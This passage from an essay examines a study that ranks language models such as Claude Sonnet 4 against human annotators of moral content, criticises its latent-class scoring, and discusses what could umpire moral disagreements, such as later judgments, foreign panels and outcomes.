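where *π_k* is how common the category is and *θⱼ*(*yᵢⱼ* | *k*) is how often annotator *j* gives that label to texts of that category. The calculation starts from a weak assumption that people are right more often than wrong. Each language model then joined the human annotators as one more member of the group. The table gives results for the three main models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) across the five foundations. Accuracy is the average of two rates, for texts with the moral content and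 texts without it:

| Texts | Annotators | Average human accuracy | Models' accuracy | Models' percentile among annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 23 trained | 67–75% | 76–90% | 63–100 |
| Reddit comments | 6 trained | 69–76% | 72–91% | 43–100 |
| News passages | 654 crowd workers | 62–64% | 72–89% | 75–98 |

Skorski and Landowska conclude that the models typically rank in the top quarter of annotators. That is a fair summary of the results for the separate foundations, although Reddit had only six annotators, so the top quarter there is one or two people. The models ranked much lower when judging whether a text had any moral content, between the 42nd and 54th percentiles for tweets and between the 14th and 57th for Reddit comments.

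On average, the models failed to mark 19.4% of the content that the method counted as moral, while people failed to mark 52.7%. The models wrongly marked 16.1% of the rest, and people 10.1%. Since people miss about half of what the method counts as moral but rarely mark anything else, a yes from a person is strong evidence and a no is weak evidence. At these rates, one yes outweighs two noes, before allowing for how rare moral content is, so the method can depart from a majority vote. This makes sense if the two people who said no overlooked something. But if they noticed a mild complaint and thought it too trivial to count as moral, the method counts a difference of opinion as a mistake.

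The method also treats annotators' errors as independent once the true category is known. But the models learned from human text, which may have included some of the labels, since these labelled collections date from 2020 to 2022. Kozminski University's *Does AI have a "better conscience" than we do?*, a popular account of the study, says the models' behaviour rests on patterns learned from past judgments. Any mistakes a model learned this way would raise its estimated accuracy, as they did in the three-judge example.

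Each model's own labels also help to determine the truth it is scored against. Suppose the method has estimated that a model is right 85% of the time and a crowd worker 60%. If they disagree about a text, and the category covers half of all texts, the odds that the model is right are

(0.85 / 0.15) × (0.40 / 0.60) ≈ 3.8 to 1.

The method then gives the model's answer a 79% chance of being correct. That answer would matter little if each text had many human labels, but the news passages had only about 1.3 each. When the model disagrees with a passage's only human label, there is no way to tell from that passage alone which of them is wrong. The high percentiles for news are therefore the least reliable.

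Skorski and Landowska came close to using a fair umpire. They picked posts in which a model had found much more moral content than people had, and an independent expert sided with the model on most of them. Some of the human misses are obvious. For example, no annotator marked a comment that calls someone's behaviour "immoral and extremely disrespectful". But the expert reviewed only posts where the model had found more, so we can't tell from their result how often people find moral content that the model misses. A fairer test would also include posts that only people had marked, and the expert wouldn't know whether a person or the model had marked each post.

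### Who could umpire a moral disagreement?

A moral umpire would have to detect the model's mistakes as reliably as the panel's. People's later judgments could serve as the umpire, much as a patient's later health does in medicine. Suppose a daughter reads her dead mother's diary after promising to burn it, and researchers ask her five years later whether that was wrong. She will have had time to reflect, but her answer may depend on what the diary contained. She may be glad she read it if it explained why her parents had separated, or wish she hadn't if it described an affair, though she broke the same promise either way. If she has also discussed it with the model, her later judgment is no fairer an umpire than the heart operations were.

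Panels from other cultures are less likely to share the raters' local prejudices, so they would help in a dispute over the café. They are only partly independent of the model, because both have learned from writing from many countries. A foreign panel may also disagree because its members would still judge differently if fully informed, in which case it measures a different target response.

The people affected by a decision know things that nobody else does. A tenant who has lost his job can say what an eviction would do to his family, but he also has an obvious interest in the verdict. Researchers can sometimes cancel out such a leaning by choosing the disputes carefully. Suppose tenants recognise 90% of wrongful evictions but only 50% of acceptable ones. If the model is the stricter judge in half of the 100 disputes and the more lenient in the other half, and is right about 30 of each,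 tenants will side with it on 54, exactly as the unbiased umpire did. If the model is the stricter judge in all 100 and right about only 40, tenants will side with it on

40 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.5 = 66.

All these umpires are people making further judgments. Tuberculosis bacteria can cause a skin reaction, a reaction in a blood sample and eventually an illness, and each is evidence of the infection whatever anyone thinks. But if moral correctness is response-dependent, wrongness consists in how people would judge the act, so an umpire has no evidence to examine apart from people's judgments.

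Medicine can use patient outcomes as an umpire between tests partly because nearly everyone agrees that a patient who lives has done better than one who dies. Doctors and patients disagree more often about whether a longer life is worth worse symptoms. Researchers can also measure what a moral decision did to people, but moral disputes are often about whether the outcome is what matters. If reading the diary hurt nobody, using harm alone as the umpire would favor whichever judge called it acceptable. A utilitarian could accept that result, but someone who thinks a promise to the dead is binding would say that the researchers had decided it in advance by choosing to measure only harm.

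Outcomes can fairly settle a disagreement when both sides agree that it rests on a prediction. The model condemned the nurse who told a man with dementia that his dead wife was coming later, on the grounds that he would spend the afternoon waiting for her. Some panel members may have called the lie harmless because they expected him to forget it within minutes. Researchers could observe care homes where nurses already give such answers and record how long the residents wait. If they wait for hours, the members who expected the man to forget have a reason to change their verdict. A member who thinks that nurses should never lie to patients would have no reason to change her verdict even if the residents forgot at once.
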